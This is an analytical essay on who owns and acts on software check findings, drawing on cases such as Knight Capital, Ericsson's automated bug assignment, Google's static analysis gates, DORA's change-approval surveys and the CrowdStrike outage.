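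The effective false positive rate is useful for predicting whether developers will keep reading the comments, which is why Google uses it, but it is a poor measure of the analysis itself. Suppose a check reports 100 real faults and sends 40 of them to people who have changed teams. If those people do nothing and the others fix everything, the effective false positive rate is 40%, even though every report is correct. Making the rules less sensitive in response would miss real faults and leave the routing problem unfixed.

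### Ninety-seven e-mails at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 after its order system malfunctioned for about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed what happened in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

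In late July, Knight installed new code on the servers that sent orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. Nobody noticed the missed server, and Knight had no written procedure that required a second technician to check the installation.

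At about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, as pre-market orders came in, an internal system at Knight began e-mailing a group of staff with messages that named the order router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these e-mails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them afterwards to diagnose the problem.

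When trading opened, 212 customer orders reached the faulty server. The old function no longer counted the shares it had bought or sold, so it kept sending orders. Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

The e-mails arrived in time and identified the fault, but nobody's job included reading them. A group address gives no particular person the duty to respond, and each recipient can reasonably assume that a colleague is looking into the problem. The SEC concluded that either a procedure to include the messages in Knight's monitoring or a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the losses.

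This conclusion has the benefit of hindsight. A reader would have had at most 89 minutes to work out why a message mentioned a function that had been out of use for nine years. If the group regularly received similar messages about harmless rejections, ignoring them would have been an understandable habit. The e-mails were also a by-product of rejected orders, not the output of a check designed to catch installation errors, so Knight is only an approximate example of a neglected finding.

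Paying attention would not have been enough either. Senior staff saw unusually large positions building up in one account as soon as the market opened. But the monitoring screen did not display the account's limits, and Knight had no procedures for when its technical staff should disconnect a malfunctioning system. These staff tried to find the fault while orders continued to go out. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function on those servers too.

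### Keeping track of owners

Assigning findings to named people assumes that the organisation knows who owns what. *Ownership at Large* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) explains why that was hard at Facebook, which had many millions of files and data tables. The owner of an artefact might be an individual, a team or an on-call rota, and could differ by purpose. For example, the person who reviews changes to a file may not be the one who responds when it fails at night. A check that looks up "the owner" without specifying the purpose can therefore send a finding to an owner who is not the right one to act on it.

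Owners also change when people change roles or the company reorganises. Among about 100,000 scheduled data-processing jobs at Facebook, Ahlgren and colleagues counted about 10,000 changes of owner in four months. A list of owners copied at the start could be wrong for up to a tenth of the jobs by the end. Some of these changes came from Facebook's own campaign to correct its records, so the usual rate was probably lower.

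Facebook built a system called Ownesty that recommends owners for artefacts, learning from logs of who has worked with them and from people's earlier decisions to accept or reject suggestions. Sometimes there is no good candidate because the best one has just left, or several are equally suitable. The recommended person can also refuse, delegate or escalate. Ahlgren and colleagues describe choosing an owner as a social process that does not depend on facts alone. A program may be able to identify who knows most about a file, but that person or their manager decides whether to accept responsibility for it.

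Gilat, Engelberg and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership* that AI agents now investigate and prioritise security findings about cloud resources, such as rented servers and databases, but that people still have to resolve them. In a vendor's survey they cite, about half of the 300 security and IT professionals spent at least as much time coordinating fixes, including finding owners, as analysing risk. In the one organisation that Gilat and colleagues studied, nobody used the standard labels for recording a resource's owner and team.

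Their own system searches tickets, code history and access logs for people connected with a resource. They tested it on 100 resources against a general-purpose AI agent that had access to the organisation's live systems but no prior knowledge of its conventions. Both scores give more weight to people with a stronger connection to the resource:

| System | Share of the known owners that it found | Share of its suggestions that were right |
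|---|---|---|
| Gilat and colleagues' system | 92.1% | 86.6% |
| General-purpose agent | 54.8% | 77.4% |

No complete list of owners existed, so the "known owners" are those whom at least one of the two systems proposed and the records confirmed. The score leaves out anyone both systems missed, so 92.1% is probably too high as an estimate of the share of all owners found. All four researchers work for Sola Security, which developed the system.

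Most of its advantage came from finding people who had built or changed a resource but weren't recorded as its owner. These people are likely to understand a finding, but their old tickets and code changes don't show whether they still have permission to change the resource, or whether a manager will give them a day to do it.

Gilat and colleagues' system does not accept software accounts as owners. If an automated process created a server, the system looks for the ticket or code change behind that process and for the people named there. The same rule could apply to code that an AI agent writes, making the person who requested or approved the change responsible for acting on what checks find in it. Their study does not test this, and it might work less well than Infer's comments did. A developer who wrote a change by hand still remembers it when the comment arrives, while someone who approved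 an agent's change may first have to work out what it does. But an agent might also write the fix, leaving less work for the person responsible. *The Semi-Executable Stack* (Feldt, Lenberg and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual paper without new data, argues that engineers should design and maintain the rules for when a person must step in and the routine for who signs off a release, along with the code.

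## What happens when a check spans two teams or two companies?

When an artefact fails a check against a rule, the artefact normally has to change. A finding from a consistency check, such as the mismatch in the pump's units, doesn't show which of the two artefacts is wrong, and both may be. If different teams maintain them, each team can reasonably think the other should do the work.

Somebody therefore has to decide which artefact is authoritative and which must change to match it. A standing rule such as "the interface specification always takes precedence" settles many cases in advance, but in some projects authority moves between artefacts as the work goes on.

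### A design model and a simulation model

In *Description Languages for Consistency Management Scenarios*, Anjorin, Yigitbas and colleagues (2018) describe an example from their research with Siemens, involving models of machines such as excavators. A design engineer maintains a computer-aided design (CAD) model, which describes the machine physically. A simulation engineer maintains a second model, which predicts how the mechanical, hydraulic and electrical parts will behave. The engineers use different tools, and most of what is in one model has no counterpart in the other. But both models contain dimensions and material properties, which have to agree before anyone can run a simulation.

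Anjorin and colleagues call a model authoritative if nobody may change it during the current step. Their sequence of steps is as follows, with invented sizes for one hydraulic cylinder:

1. The engineers create their first versions largely independently, often reusing older work. The cylinder has an inner diameter of 80 mm in the design model and 100 mm in the simulation model.
2. The design model is authoritative, so the simulation model changes to 80 mm.
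3. The simulation shows that the excavator's arm is too weak. The simulation engineer tries larger cylinders and chooses 90 mm, which gives about 27% more force at the same pressure.
4. The models disagree again, and this time both are authoritative.
5. The simulation engineer passes on a proposed version of the design model with a 90 mm cylinder.
6. The design engineer decides how to fit the proposal into the main design. There is too little room for 90 mm, so the new version has 85 mm.
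7. The simulation model changes to 85 mm, and the engineers can test the design again.

At step 4, a program could easily make the numbers equal, but neither way of doing so is acceptable. Copying 80 mm into the simulation model would discard the result the simulation was run to find, and copying 90 mm into the design model might produce a cylinder that doesn't fit. The engineers have to make a design decision, and each knows only part of what it depends on.

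Anjorin and colleagues conclude that programs can check consistency and pass on changes when there are no conflicts to resolve. In this project, people merge changes by hand, and the researchers doubt that anyone could ever automate this meaningfully. A language model might now draft the merged design, but the engineer responsible for the design would still have to accept it.

The example also shows why making a consistency check a gate can be a mistake. Between steps 3 and 7, the models differ for a good reason, and a gate that blocked every mismatch would block the simulation engineer's normal work. An advisory check would be more suitable there, with a gate only when the company releases the design for manufacture.

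A plan is not always authoritative over the code generated from it. In another of the Siemens projects, software uses a plan to generate the code that drives a manufacturing machine, but the machine's operator sometimes improves the code directly, for example to speed up an operation. Generating the code again would erase the improvement, so the operator's version becomes authoritative for a time, while the manufacturing engineer decides which changes to copy back into the plan.

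### Missing links between requirements and code

A program needs a list of matching components before it can compare the cylinder in two models. If the engineers developed the models separately, nobody has recorded the matches. Anjorin and colleagues found them hard to establish afterwards because the number of possible combinations can be very large.

The same problem arises between written requirements and code. Traceability means keeping recorded links between related artefacts, such as a requirement and the code that implements it. Without these links, anyone checking a requirement first has to find the relevant code, which may belong to another department.

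*LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements* (Zhou, Towey and Chen, 2026) describes a check of this kind at the carmaker NIO. The check uses two AI agents. The first reads the requirements, extracts rules that a program can test, and separately lists statements too vague or contradictory to test. The second compares the rules with the source code without running it.

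The first agent reported 75 issues in 222 items, about one for every three. One password policy required certain kinds of characters but gave an example that broke its own rules, and nobody had noticed for more than a year. The second agent examined the code for in-vehicle Wi-Fi, which had already passed earlier tests, and marked eight findings "Fail" or "Unknown". The researchers found no false positives among the findings they checked by hand, and the developers fixed one high-priority fault.

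A few findings remained in dispute. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to incomplete links between requirements and code and to missing traceability information from other departments, rather than to their method. That is plausible, but a tool that needs complete links to reach a definite answer also has a technical limitation. One of the three researchers works for NIO. They describe the results as preliminary and did not measure how many rules the first agent missed.

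One of their examples shows that a correct finding may not settle what needs fixing. A requirement stated that a Wi-Fi hotspot should switch off when the system was "not in use", without defining the phrase. The code switched it off after certain local signs of inactivity. The agent found no evidence that the code took account of the state of the whole system, and reported a mismatch with high confidence. The researchers concluded that the defect was in the requirement, not the code. The programmers could not have resolved the mismatch by themselves, because somebody with authority over the requirement had to say what "not in use" meant.

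### Exchanging models between companies

A senior manager can order two departments in the same company to share their files, but access between companies depends on what they have agreed. Each company may have good reasons to keep its designs confidential.

*Cross-Organizational SysML Model Integration* (Li, Brix and Husung, 2026) describes a typical arrangement in which a manufacturer divides its product into subsystems and sends each supplier an extract of the manufacturer's model. The extract specifies what the subsystem must do and how it connects to the rest of the product. The supplier designs the subsystem with its own methods and tools and returns its own model, which the manufacturer adds to the whole. A supplier with only an extract can check its work against the specification but not against the rest of the product, so it may not learn of a conflict with another supplier's part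 until the manufacturer has combined the two.

Li and colleagues asked people who work with such models to rate eight predefined problems from 1 (not an issue) to 5 (a very significant issue). Their survey ran mainly between May and July 2025 and produced 29 usable responses:

| Problem | Mean rating | Share of ratings that were 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts in names and meanings | 3.97 | 65.5% |
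| Missing traceability links | 3.90 | 58.6% |
| Different file formats | 3.68 | 60.7% |
| Mismatches in behaviour and logic | 3.55 | 58.6% |
| Differences in structure and level of detail | 3.55 | 51.7% |
| Incomplete or incorrect metadata | 3.25 | 39.3% |
| Problems with interfaces and ports | 3.24 | 34.5% |
| Different modelling methods | 3.11 | 35.7% |

With only 29 respondents, the order of the top few problems is uncertain. Fifteen respondents rarely or never took part in exchanging models between companies, and they gave slightly higher ratings than the others to naming conflicts and missing links, the top two problems in the table. Respondents with more frequent exchanges gave higher ratings to mismatched behaviour, file formats and metadata. The survey also compares roles, but the groups are tiny and overlap. Eight respondents had experience at manufacturers, 8 at suppliers, 11 as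 tool providers or consultants and 6 as researchers.

None of the eight problems concerned contracts, permission or who pays for the work, so the ratings cannot show whether these matter more than file formats. In their written answers, respondents did raise some of these issues, including companies that realised too late that they would need to exchange models, and legal or contractual requirements to deliver documents. If the contract makes a document the official deliverable, two models can agree while the document contains an error. Respondents also mentioned restricted access to model data, but Li and colleagues group this with tool limitations, so it is unclear whether the software or the other company restricted it.

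The high rating for names and meanings makes sense. If one company's "pump" includes the motor and another's does not, a program that compares the weights of the two pumps will report an error where there is none. A shared modelling language does not solve this, since the companies can still use the same word for different things.

Digital twins, computer models that represent a real object or process, are an extreme case. For *Current Trends in Digital Twin Development, Maintenance, and Operation*, Muctadir, Manrique Negrin and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people who work with digital twins, 10 from industry and 9 from universities. The researchers regard keeping a twin's models consistent as one of three key challenges, but their interviewees did not share a definition of a digital twin. Four did not count the physical object as part of the twin. Eleven thought information should flow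 in both directions between the object and its model, while others described a flow only from the object to the model.

These differences affect whether the machine or the model is authoritative. If information flows only from a machine to its model, a mismatch normally means that the model is out of date. If it flows both ways, the model may be right and the machine may need adjusting. Two engineers could therefore agree on the rule "the twin must match the machine" but disagree about what to do when a check finds a mismatch.

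In the survey by Li and colleagues, about 83% of respondents gave high ratings to using AI to find conflicts in meaning. But the same share wanted people to verify everything the AI did, and the rest wanted it only to make suggestions while people did most of the work. AI may make it easier to find disagreements between two companies' models, but the respondents still want an engineer to decide what to do about them.

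### When the customer does the final test

Sometimes a supplier can't complete its checks because the last one happens on someone else's premises. *When Continuous Delivery Is Not an Option* (Klotins, Ahlgren and colleagues, 2025) studied four large companies that wanted to automate more of how they build, test and deliver software.

One company supplies automation systems for factories and power plants. It tests complete systems in mock facilities, but it can verify some functions only after installation at the customer's site. This final stage involves the customer's machinery and outside auditors, and is meant to show that the whole facility is safe. The supplier can therefore automate its own tests but not the final decision.

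The second company makes a car component. Once the carmaker installs it, the carmaker is responsible for it, and the supplier has few ways to update it or get data from it. Regulations also require the supplier to be able to update the software for up to ten years after production of the car ends. Including development and production, the supplier may have to support the same software for more than 25 years. Klotins and colleagues mention keeping an old Windows XP computer on a shelf in case somebody needs to rebuild the software. Whoever maintains the checks would have to keep the old ones running for just as long.

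The difficulties at the other two companies were more internal. A retailer's online shop had a team of 15 to 20 engineers who controlled their own release process, but their system depended on supply-chain systems that other units and partners changed at a different pace. A chemical company investigated reorganising its largely outsourced software work but dropped the idea. One important reason was internal resistance, since the change could have made several roles and departments unnecessary.

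Klotins and colleagues conclude that most of the constraints came from organisational inertia and the companies' market positions rather than from technology. They add that organisational barriers made the technical constraints hard to remove. This supports the common claim about ownership and team boundaries, but not strongly. The study has one expert per company, each of whom helped write the paper, and the researchers deliberately sought companies that could not adopt the full approach. Their ratings of the chemical company also conflict, since one table lists automation there as not feasible and another as planned.

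Some of the constraints do not result from poor organisation, and better cooperation between teams would not remove them. A power plant's operator has good reason to insist on testing a safety system on site, and the automation supplier's customers had little interest in frequent new features.

### Automated bug assignment at Ericsson

A check often creates work for one team and saves work for another. The best-documented example among these sources comes from the telecommunications company Ericsson, which built a program to decide who should receive each bug report. The program automates routing between teams, which any consistency check spanning teams needs, but it is not itself such a check. *Adopting Automated Bug Assignment in Practice* (Borg, Jonsson and colleagues, 2022) traces the program's history from research that began in 2011, using interviews with nine people, records of 56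 project meetings and data from Ericsson's bug-tracking system.

Ericsson's 4G and 5G systems have more than 20 main modules, from applications at the top to radio hardware at the bottom. Several teams maintain each module, and thousands of engineers in several countries work on the systems. Every morning, engineers from each module look through the new bug reports and take those that clearly belong to their module. Very senior engineers called coordinators then assign the rest. Few people know the whole system well enough to do this, and the work was taking time they needed for other technical problems.

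The program uses the words in a report, along with details such as its severity and the site that submitted it, to predict which module will resolve the report. Ericsson chose logistic regression, a simple statistical method, because more elaborate ones were harder to maintain and not much more accurate. In 2017, the first developer heard that turning the research prototype into a product would take two weeks.

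At first, the program added a recommendation to every report but assigned none. After about a year, its accuracy was roughly 50%, compared with 75–78% for manual routing. A line manager then set a target of 70% by November 2018. The developers got close to 65%, and the project went on hold.

The developers made progress with a module for which the predictions were unusually good. At a two-day workshop in late 2018, they and the module's representatives agreed that the program should assign a report only when its confidence exceeded a threshold, which each module could adjust, and that people would continue to assign the rest. A manager from this module, who knew the company's internal politics well, promised to deal with early mistakes and suggested which modules to approach next. The program made its first assignment without human involvement on 10 April 2019, and by the end of that year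 it covered all the 4G and 5G modules.

| Who predicted or assigned | Which reports | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | All reports, before automatic assignment | 75–78% |
| Program | All reports, 2018 | About 50%, later close to 65% |
| Program | All reports, after it began assigning them | About 50% or 62.5% (the paper gives both) |
| Program | Only those it assigned itself, about 30% of the total | 75% on average |

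Borg and colleagues write that the program roughly matches the coordinators' accuracy. But the program assigned only the reports it was confident about, which were probably easier than average. The coordinators' figure covers easy and difficult reports alike, so they might have assigned more than 75% of the easy ones correctly. Resolution time is better evidence for the program. The reports it assigned took around 21% less time to resolve, in an analysis that allowed for the uncertainty of its predictions. Some of this gain is probably because the program can assign reports at night that would otherwise wait for the next day's meeting.

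Assigning reports automatically saves the coordinators time, but when a report goes to the wrong module, most of the wasted time falls on that module's engineers. Ericsson estimates that assigning a report takes three senior engineers two minutes each, so 100 automatic assignments save 10 hours. One manager estimated that each wrongly assigned report wastes 5 to 10 hours. If that is typical, misdirecting one or two more reports per hundred than the coordinators would have cancels the saving, leaving aside the value of faster repairs.

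This helps to explain why the team responsible for one large module near the bottom of the system initially opted out of automatic assignment. Its maintenance leader said that reports tended to stay with the module once they arrived, and that passing them on took a lot of effort. He already considered the manual process, which was about 75% accurate, too wasteful, and he wanted at least 85% from the program. He also wanted it to wait until experienced engineers had commented on a report, partly out of respect for their work, although he would accept automatic assignment when the program's confidence was very high.

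The developers saw it differently. The module's team once rejected a report because it had come from the program and not from the coordinators, and the developers replied with extensive statistics on the accuracy of both. One developer complained that it was hard for anyone to hand a report to this team, but acknowledged that the team was always dealing with emergencies and had to support many old products. Still, the developers thought a permanent exemption would have harmed the project by setting a bad example for other modules.

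A refusal like this is easier to defend if the program performs equally well for everyone. From the summer of 2020, the program's accuracy for the resisting module varied between 65% and 85%, compared with an average of around 80% for the module that had adopted it first. The program also assigned a smaller share of the resisting module's reports, below 20% on average. So the resisting module probably had somewhat more errors per assignment, but the difference in accuracy was too small to explain all of the resistance. The amount of trouble each error caused the module also mattered, and no exemption or threshold would have reduced that.

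The developers said the organisation's inertia was harder to overcome than the technical problems. They had to persuade many people, and no single person could decide for all of them. The manager who helped them had found that tools were harder to introduce when one person had to spend 15 minutes to save someone else a day.

Their judgement deserves weight because they did both kinds of work, although they also became co-authors of the paper and had an interest in the program's success. The project stopped in 2018 because the predictions were not accurate enough, and it restarted after a design change made mistakes less common, so a purely organisational explanation does not fit. The threshold was a technical feature that also solved a political problem, because it gave each module some control over what the program sent it.

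Borg and colleagues contrast Ericsson with a Turkish bank where a similar program assigns every incoming report. Researchers recorded no objections at the bank, even though about 15% of the assignments were wrong. Borg and colleagues attribute Ericsson's greater difficulties mainly to its size and the complexity of its products.

### Conway's law and the evidence from Microsoft

The match between Ericsson's modules and its teams is an example of Conway's law. In *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968), Melvin Conway argued that organisations design systems whose structure copies their own communication patterns. If two groups rarely talk, the parts they build will probably meet at a single interface, and mistakes about that interface may go unnoticed. If Conway was right, companies most need consistency checks between teams that rarely talk, and those teams will also find it hardest to agree on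 a check.

In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008) tested whether organisational structure could predict faults in Microsoft's Windows Vista. For each of more than 3,000 compiled program files, they calculated eight organisational measures, such as how many engineers had edited the code, how many of them had since left, and how widely the work was spread across the company. They then used these measures in a statistical model to predict which files would be prone to failure after release.

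About 86% of the files that the model identified as failure-prone really were, and it found 84% of all such files. The corresponding figures were 79% and 80% for a model based on the amount of code change, and 79% and 66% for one based on code complexity. The organisational measures therefore did better than several common technical ones, though their lead over the amount of change was modest.

Later results were mixed. *Merits of Organizational Metrics in Defect Prediction* (Caglayan and colleagues, 2015) repeated the study on another company's large software system. Organisational measures again predicted faults better than the amount of change did, but a model that used bugs found before release did better still. *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?* (Bird and colleagues, 2009) studied Windows Vista again and found a negligible difference in failures between components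 built by teams in one place and those built by teams spread over several.

These studies are about faults in software, not about whether teams adopt checks. Also, a good predictor of faults need not be a cause of them. For example, difficult code may attract many engineers from different departments and also contain many faults, in which case moving those engineers into one team would leave most of the faults in place.

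## When may a check stop a release, and who may overrule it?

When an advisory check becomes a gate, someone needs the authority to hold back other people's work, including work that a manager has promised to a customer. Someone also needs the authority to grant waivers, because rules have exceptions and some findings are wrong. Whoever grants a waiver must record the reason, so that others can later tell whether the risk was properly considered.

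A company depends more on its gates when no person makes the final decision to release. Rajapakse and colleagues distinguish continuous delivery from continuous deployment. In continuous delivery, the software is always ready to release, and a person with the relevant authority decides what to release and when. In continuous deployment, every change that passes all the gates goes to customers automatically.

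It is hard to decide who may grant waivers. Suppose team B's pump software is due on Friday and the unit check fails. The team's manager believes that a later module converts the units. She may well be right, but she also has the most to lose from a delay. If she can waive the gate alone, it is little more than an advisory check with added paperwork. The check's maintainer has the opposite bias, because a fault that gets through reflects badly on the check, while other people bear the consequences of a late release. NASA requires both the engineering and the safety authority to approve a waiver, which addresses this problem but takes time.

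The written reason also helps the check maintainer. If forty waivers in a year have the reason "converted in a later module", the script needs to read that module.

### Google's two thresholds

According to Sadowski and colleagues, a check at Google may break the build only if the problems it reports are easy to understand and fix, it concerns correctness and not style, and it produces no effective false positives. A check that appears in code review may produce up to 10% effective false positives. The first author initially chose this cutoff "somewhat arbitrarily", according to a footnote, but it seems to suit developers and matches the one used for similar systems at other companies. Sadowski and colleagues report no experiment that compared it with 5% or 20%.

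Counting "effective false positives" is a poor way to judge a check that can block a build, because these are findings that developers ignore, and nobody can ignore a broken build. A developer who rewrites correct code to satisfy the check has arguably acted on the finding, so the check could be wrong quite often and still have few effective false positives. Google addresses this by adding that the analysis should never stop the build for correct code.

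Google's compiler team found that developers ignored warnings, so by January 2018 the company showed findings in C++ and Java code either as errors that stop the build or as comments in code review, instead of as compiler warnings. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015), a paper on the code review system, adds that checks in the build must slow compilation by less than 5%.

Google has to remove existing violations of a new rule before turning it into a gate, because the gate would otherwise break the builds of people who had done nothing new. To do this, the Error Prone team sends code owners ready-made corrections. In a survey of developers who had received one, 57% were happy about it, 41% were neutral and 2% were negative. The corrections probably make gates much easier to accept, because the team that wants the rule does most of the work of fixing the code.

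The method works only if a program can write the correction. Google leaves a check in code review if fixing the faults it finds means restructuring code by hand, even when those faults are serious enough to justify a gate. A severe fault can therefore get weaker enforcement than a minor one that is easy to detect and repair. This is reasonable for a company that can replace faulty server software quickly and cheaply, as Google usually can, but it would be a poor rule for aircraft software.

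### How often a gate is wrong

A gate that seems accurate can still be wrong most of the times it stops someone. Take 1,000 changes, of which 20 are faulty, and a gate that catches 90% of the faulty changes and wrongly stops 5% of the others. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Stopped | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Sound changes | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All changes | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

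The gate is right about 949 of the 1,000 changes, but only 18 of its 67 stops (27%) are correct. Developers notice the stops and not the 931 sound changes that went through, so to them the gate looks wrong nearly three times out of four.

The 5% in this example is a share of sound changes, whereas Google's 10% is a share of findings. For only one stop in ten to be wrong, the gate could wrongly stop only 2 of the 980 sound changes, or about 0.2%. Anyone who sets or reports a "false alarm rate" needs to say which they mean.

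A gate can be useful even if most of its stops are wrong. If each wrong stop takes up an hour, the team spends 49 hours to catch 18 faults, or about 2.7 hours per fault. That is little time to spend on a fault that would shut down a customer's pump, but a lot for a badly named variable. The share of stops that are right also depends on how common faults are. With 100 faulty changes instead of 20, the same gate would make 90 right stops and 45 wrong ones, so 67% would be right. A careful team will therefore see a lower share of right stops than a careless team using the same gate, and will have better grounds for complaining about it.

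### Ten reasonable gates

Now let ten teams, responsible for security, privacy, performance and so on, each add a gate that wrongly stops only 1% of sound changes. If their errors are independent, the share of sound changes that passes all ten is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

Together, the ten gates stop nearly 10% of sound changes, or about 94 of the 980. The share would fall to 1% if the same unusual code triggered all ten gates, and rise to 10% if no two gates ever stopped the same sound change.

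Each team's request for a gate is reasonable, because the gate makes about ten mistakes per thousand changes and prevents faults the team would otherwise have to fix. But the delays fall on the developers, and none of the ten teams sees what the other nine gates do. The tenth team is also hard to turn down, because its gate is no worse than the first team's.

Whoever runs the shared build system is the obvious candidate to set a limit, since all the stops pass through it. Google's platform team already has a similar power, and switches off code review checks that too many developers mark as not useful. Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues write that the team may also switch off a check that slows the system down, or one whose reported bugs nobody fixes. They say that check writers are highly motivated to fix their checks, both by this threat and by pride in their work.

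The limit on false alarms could apply to all gates combined. If a company accepts that its gates may wrongly stop 2% of sound changes, ten teams get about 0.2% each, and an eleventh has to wait to add a gate until the others reduce their false alarms. A platform team can measure the annoyance false alarms cause more easily than it can judge the harm a missed privacy fault would do, so the limit needs the agreement of a manager who answers for both late and faulty releases. Google's rule of zero false alarms avoids the need to divide a limit among teams, because the total stays at zero however many gates are added.

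### Approval by people outside the team

Many companies have a change advisory board, a committee outside the development team that must approve changes before they go live. The best-known evidence on such boards comes from DORA, a research programme (now part of Google Cloud) that surveys people who build and run software.

Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* (2014), which analyses more than 9,200 survey responses, found that teams delivered changes much more slowly when outside approval was required, with no effect on the time to restore service and a negligible effect on failed changes. In the book *Accelerate*, Forsgren, Humble and Kim (2018) also found no correlation between outside approval and failed changes, but they found that it was associated with slower recovery. They called it "worse than having no change approval process at all". DORA's similarly titled annual report,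 *Accelerate* (2019), stated that respondents whose organisations had a formal outside approval process were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. It found no evidence that such approval was associated with fewer failures.

In DORA's *Survey Questions*, respondents rate how strongly they agree that a senior manager must approve all significant changes, and that an external body must approve changes to live systems. They also estimate what percentage of their changes degrade the service and need repair. Nobody checks these estimates against incident records.

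The 2.6 figure reflects speed as well as reliability, because DORA sorts respondents into performance groups by how often they release, how long a change takes to go live, how fast they recover and how many changes fail. A board that meets every two weeks slows changes almost by definition, so it could push a company towards the low group without causing any more failures.

The finding about failures matters more for the argument over gates, but it is weaker than it sounds. In the 2014 survey, the rate of failed changes did not correlate with any specific practice. If the rate was too noisy to show the effect of automated testing, for example, it could easily have missed the effect of a board. The rate also counts a brief slowdown and a day-long outage as one failure each, so a board that prevented only the worst outages would barely change it.

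The direction of causation is also uncertain. A company with fragile software and a history of outages has good reason to create a board, and the fragility would make it slow and unreliable with or without one. DORA surveyed people at a single point in time, recruited them through mailing lists, social media and personal networks, and based its statistical model on correlations. It controlled for industry and company size, which makes it less likely that the result merely reflects slow, heavily regulated banks, but it had no comparable way to control for how fragile each system was. A company could test this better by sending a random half of its medium-risk changes to the board and comparing the incidents that followed between the two halves.

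DORA has not reversed the finding since 2019, but it shows little sign of having tested it again. DORA kept "streamlined change approval" in its Core model, a summary of its best-supported results, and its current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, still cites the 2019 report. Neither *Accelerate State of DevOps 2024* (2024) nor *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), both from DORA, has a chapter on the subject. DORA acknowledges that some of its findings recur every year while others change, and it does not share its raw data, so outsiders cannot redo the analysis. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, writes that AI improves throughput but often reduces stability, and the case for lighter approval is based on surveys from before most teams worked with AI.

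*The New Change Management*, a separate survey by the consultancy Forrester, reports that sending every change to a board, whatever its risk, did not correlate with better availability or fewer failures. Effective change management, however, correlated strongly with availability. This suggests that the problem is treating all changes alike, more than requiring approval at all. DORA's guidance likewise recommends extra scrutiny for high-risk changes.

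Critics of boards also point to how rarely they reject changes. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority studied about a million changes at financial firms, according to High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023). Boards approved over 90% of major changes, and at some firms they rejected none during 2019. These approval rates are weak evidence of rubber-stamping without a count of the bad changes among those approved. If only 2% of changes are faulty, as in the invented example, a perfect board would approve 98%, and a board that saw 50 such changes in a year would have a 36% chance of seeing no faulty ones.

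None of this is evidence against automated gates. DORA counts the statement "A failing test will stop the team from deploying the system" towards good practice. Forsgren, Humble and Kim recommend combining peer review with an automated process that rejects bad changes.

### CrowdStrike and the passing check

A gate can also do harm by passing a faulty change, if people treat the pass as sufficient reason to ship. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update to the Windows version of its Falcon sensor, a program that monitors computers for signs of attack. The update crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's estimate, reported in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. These were under 1% of all Windows devices but included machines at hospitals and airlines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes.

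CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between a definitions file, which stated that one type of detection rule used 21 inputs, and the sensor's code, which supplied only 20. Before each update, a program called the Content Validator checked new rules against the definitions file. It therefore passed a rule that needed the 21st input, and on customers' computers the sensor tried to read a value that wasn't there. CrowdStrike says that the validator had a logic error, but the validator's check was consistent with the definitions file, which misstated how many inputs the code supplied.

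The mismatch had existed since February. It stayed hidden because every earlier test and rule had an "accept anything" wildcard in the 21st field, so the sensor never read the missing value. CrowdStrike had released four such rules in March and April without trouble.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives three grounds for shipping the update: the tests in March, "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator", and the earlier successful releases. None of these had exercised the 21st input, although they looked like three independent sources of evidence. A second gate that relied on the same definitions file would also have passed the update.

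A check that the definitions file matched the code would have caught the mismatch. CrowdStrike wrote one on the day of the crash and had it in use eight days later, so it cannot have been very difficult. The company's account contains no sign that a team had proposed the check earlier and met resistance. It seems that nobody had thought of it, which makes the missing check a poor example of an organisational barrier.

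The release process was more clearly an organisational choice. CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor in stages, starting with its own computers, and let customers stay one or two versions behind. Updates to the detection rules had neither protection, because the company wanted to respond quickly to new attacks. Speed does matter here, since a customer who waits a day for a new rule is exposed for that day.

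CrowdStrike has since added tests for every new rule and a staged release, in which a small group of machines gets the update first and larger groups follow if nothing goes wrong. Problems on real machines at any stage can therefore stop the release. If engineers had stopped the faulty update after a first stage that reached 1% of the affected computers, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. All this comes from the company's own account, which it published while two outside firms were still reviewing the code.

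### Ignored advice and ways around gates

The argument for strict gates is that a developer who would fix an advisory finding in a quiet week may put it off the day before a launch, whereas a gate applies however busy the developer is. Google's switch from warnings to errors supports part of this argument. Developers there did ignore warnings, but nobody measured whether deadlines were the reason.

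However, Sadowski and colleagues report that Google engineers voluntarily fix thousands of problems a day before the code is merged. Many of these findings appear in code review, where a colleague can see whether the author ignored them and can click "Please fix". The check is advisory, but the code still needs the colleague's approval. This puts some pressure on the author to act on a finding without letting an imperfect program block anyone, although a colleague on the same team may be under the same deadline.

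Opponents of strict gates argue that people learn to go around them. Developers at Google did something similar even with an advisory check. A C++ style checker was also running by mistake on Objective-C files, and Objective-C developers hid all its results. When Google stopped letting individuals customise what they saw, people began to report broken checks, and the company found and fixed this one. Removing the workaround helped only because a check maintainer responded to the complaints.

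The evidence on release gates is thinner. High Scalability reports that after an outage at Swedbank, the regulator found that none of the bank's controls had caught a departure from its documented change process. This shows that people can depart from a process without triggering its controls, but not that they did so because the process was strict. DORA also found that more approvals were associated with larger and less frequent releases. One plausible reason is that teams bundle changes to go through approval once, which is permitted but makes each change harder to examine.

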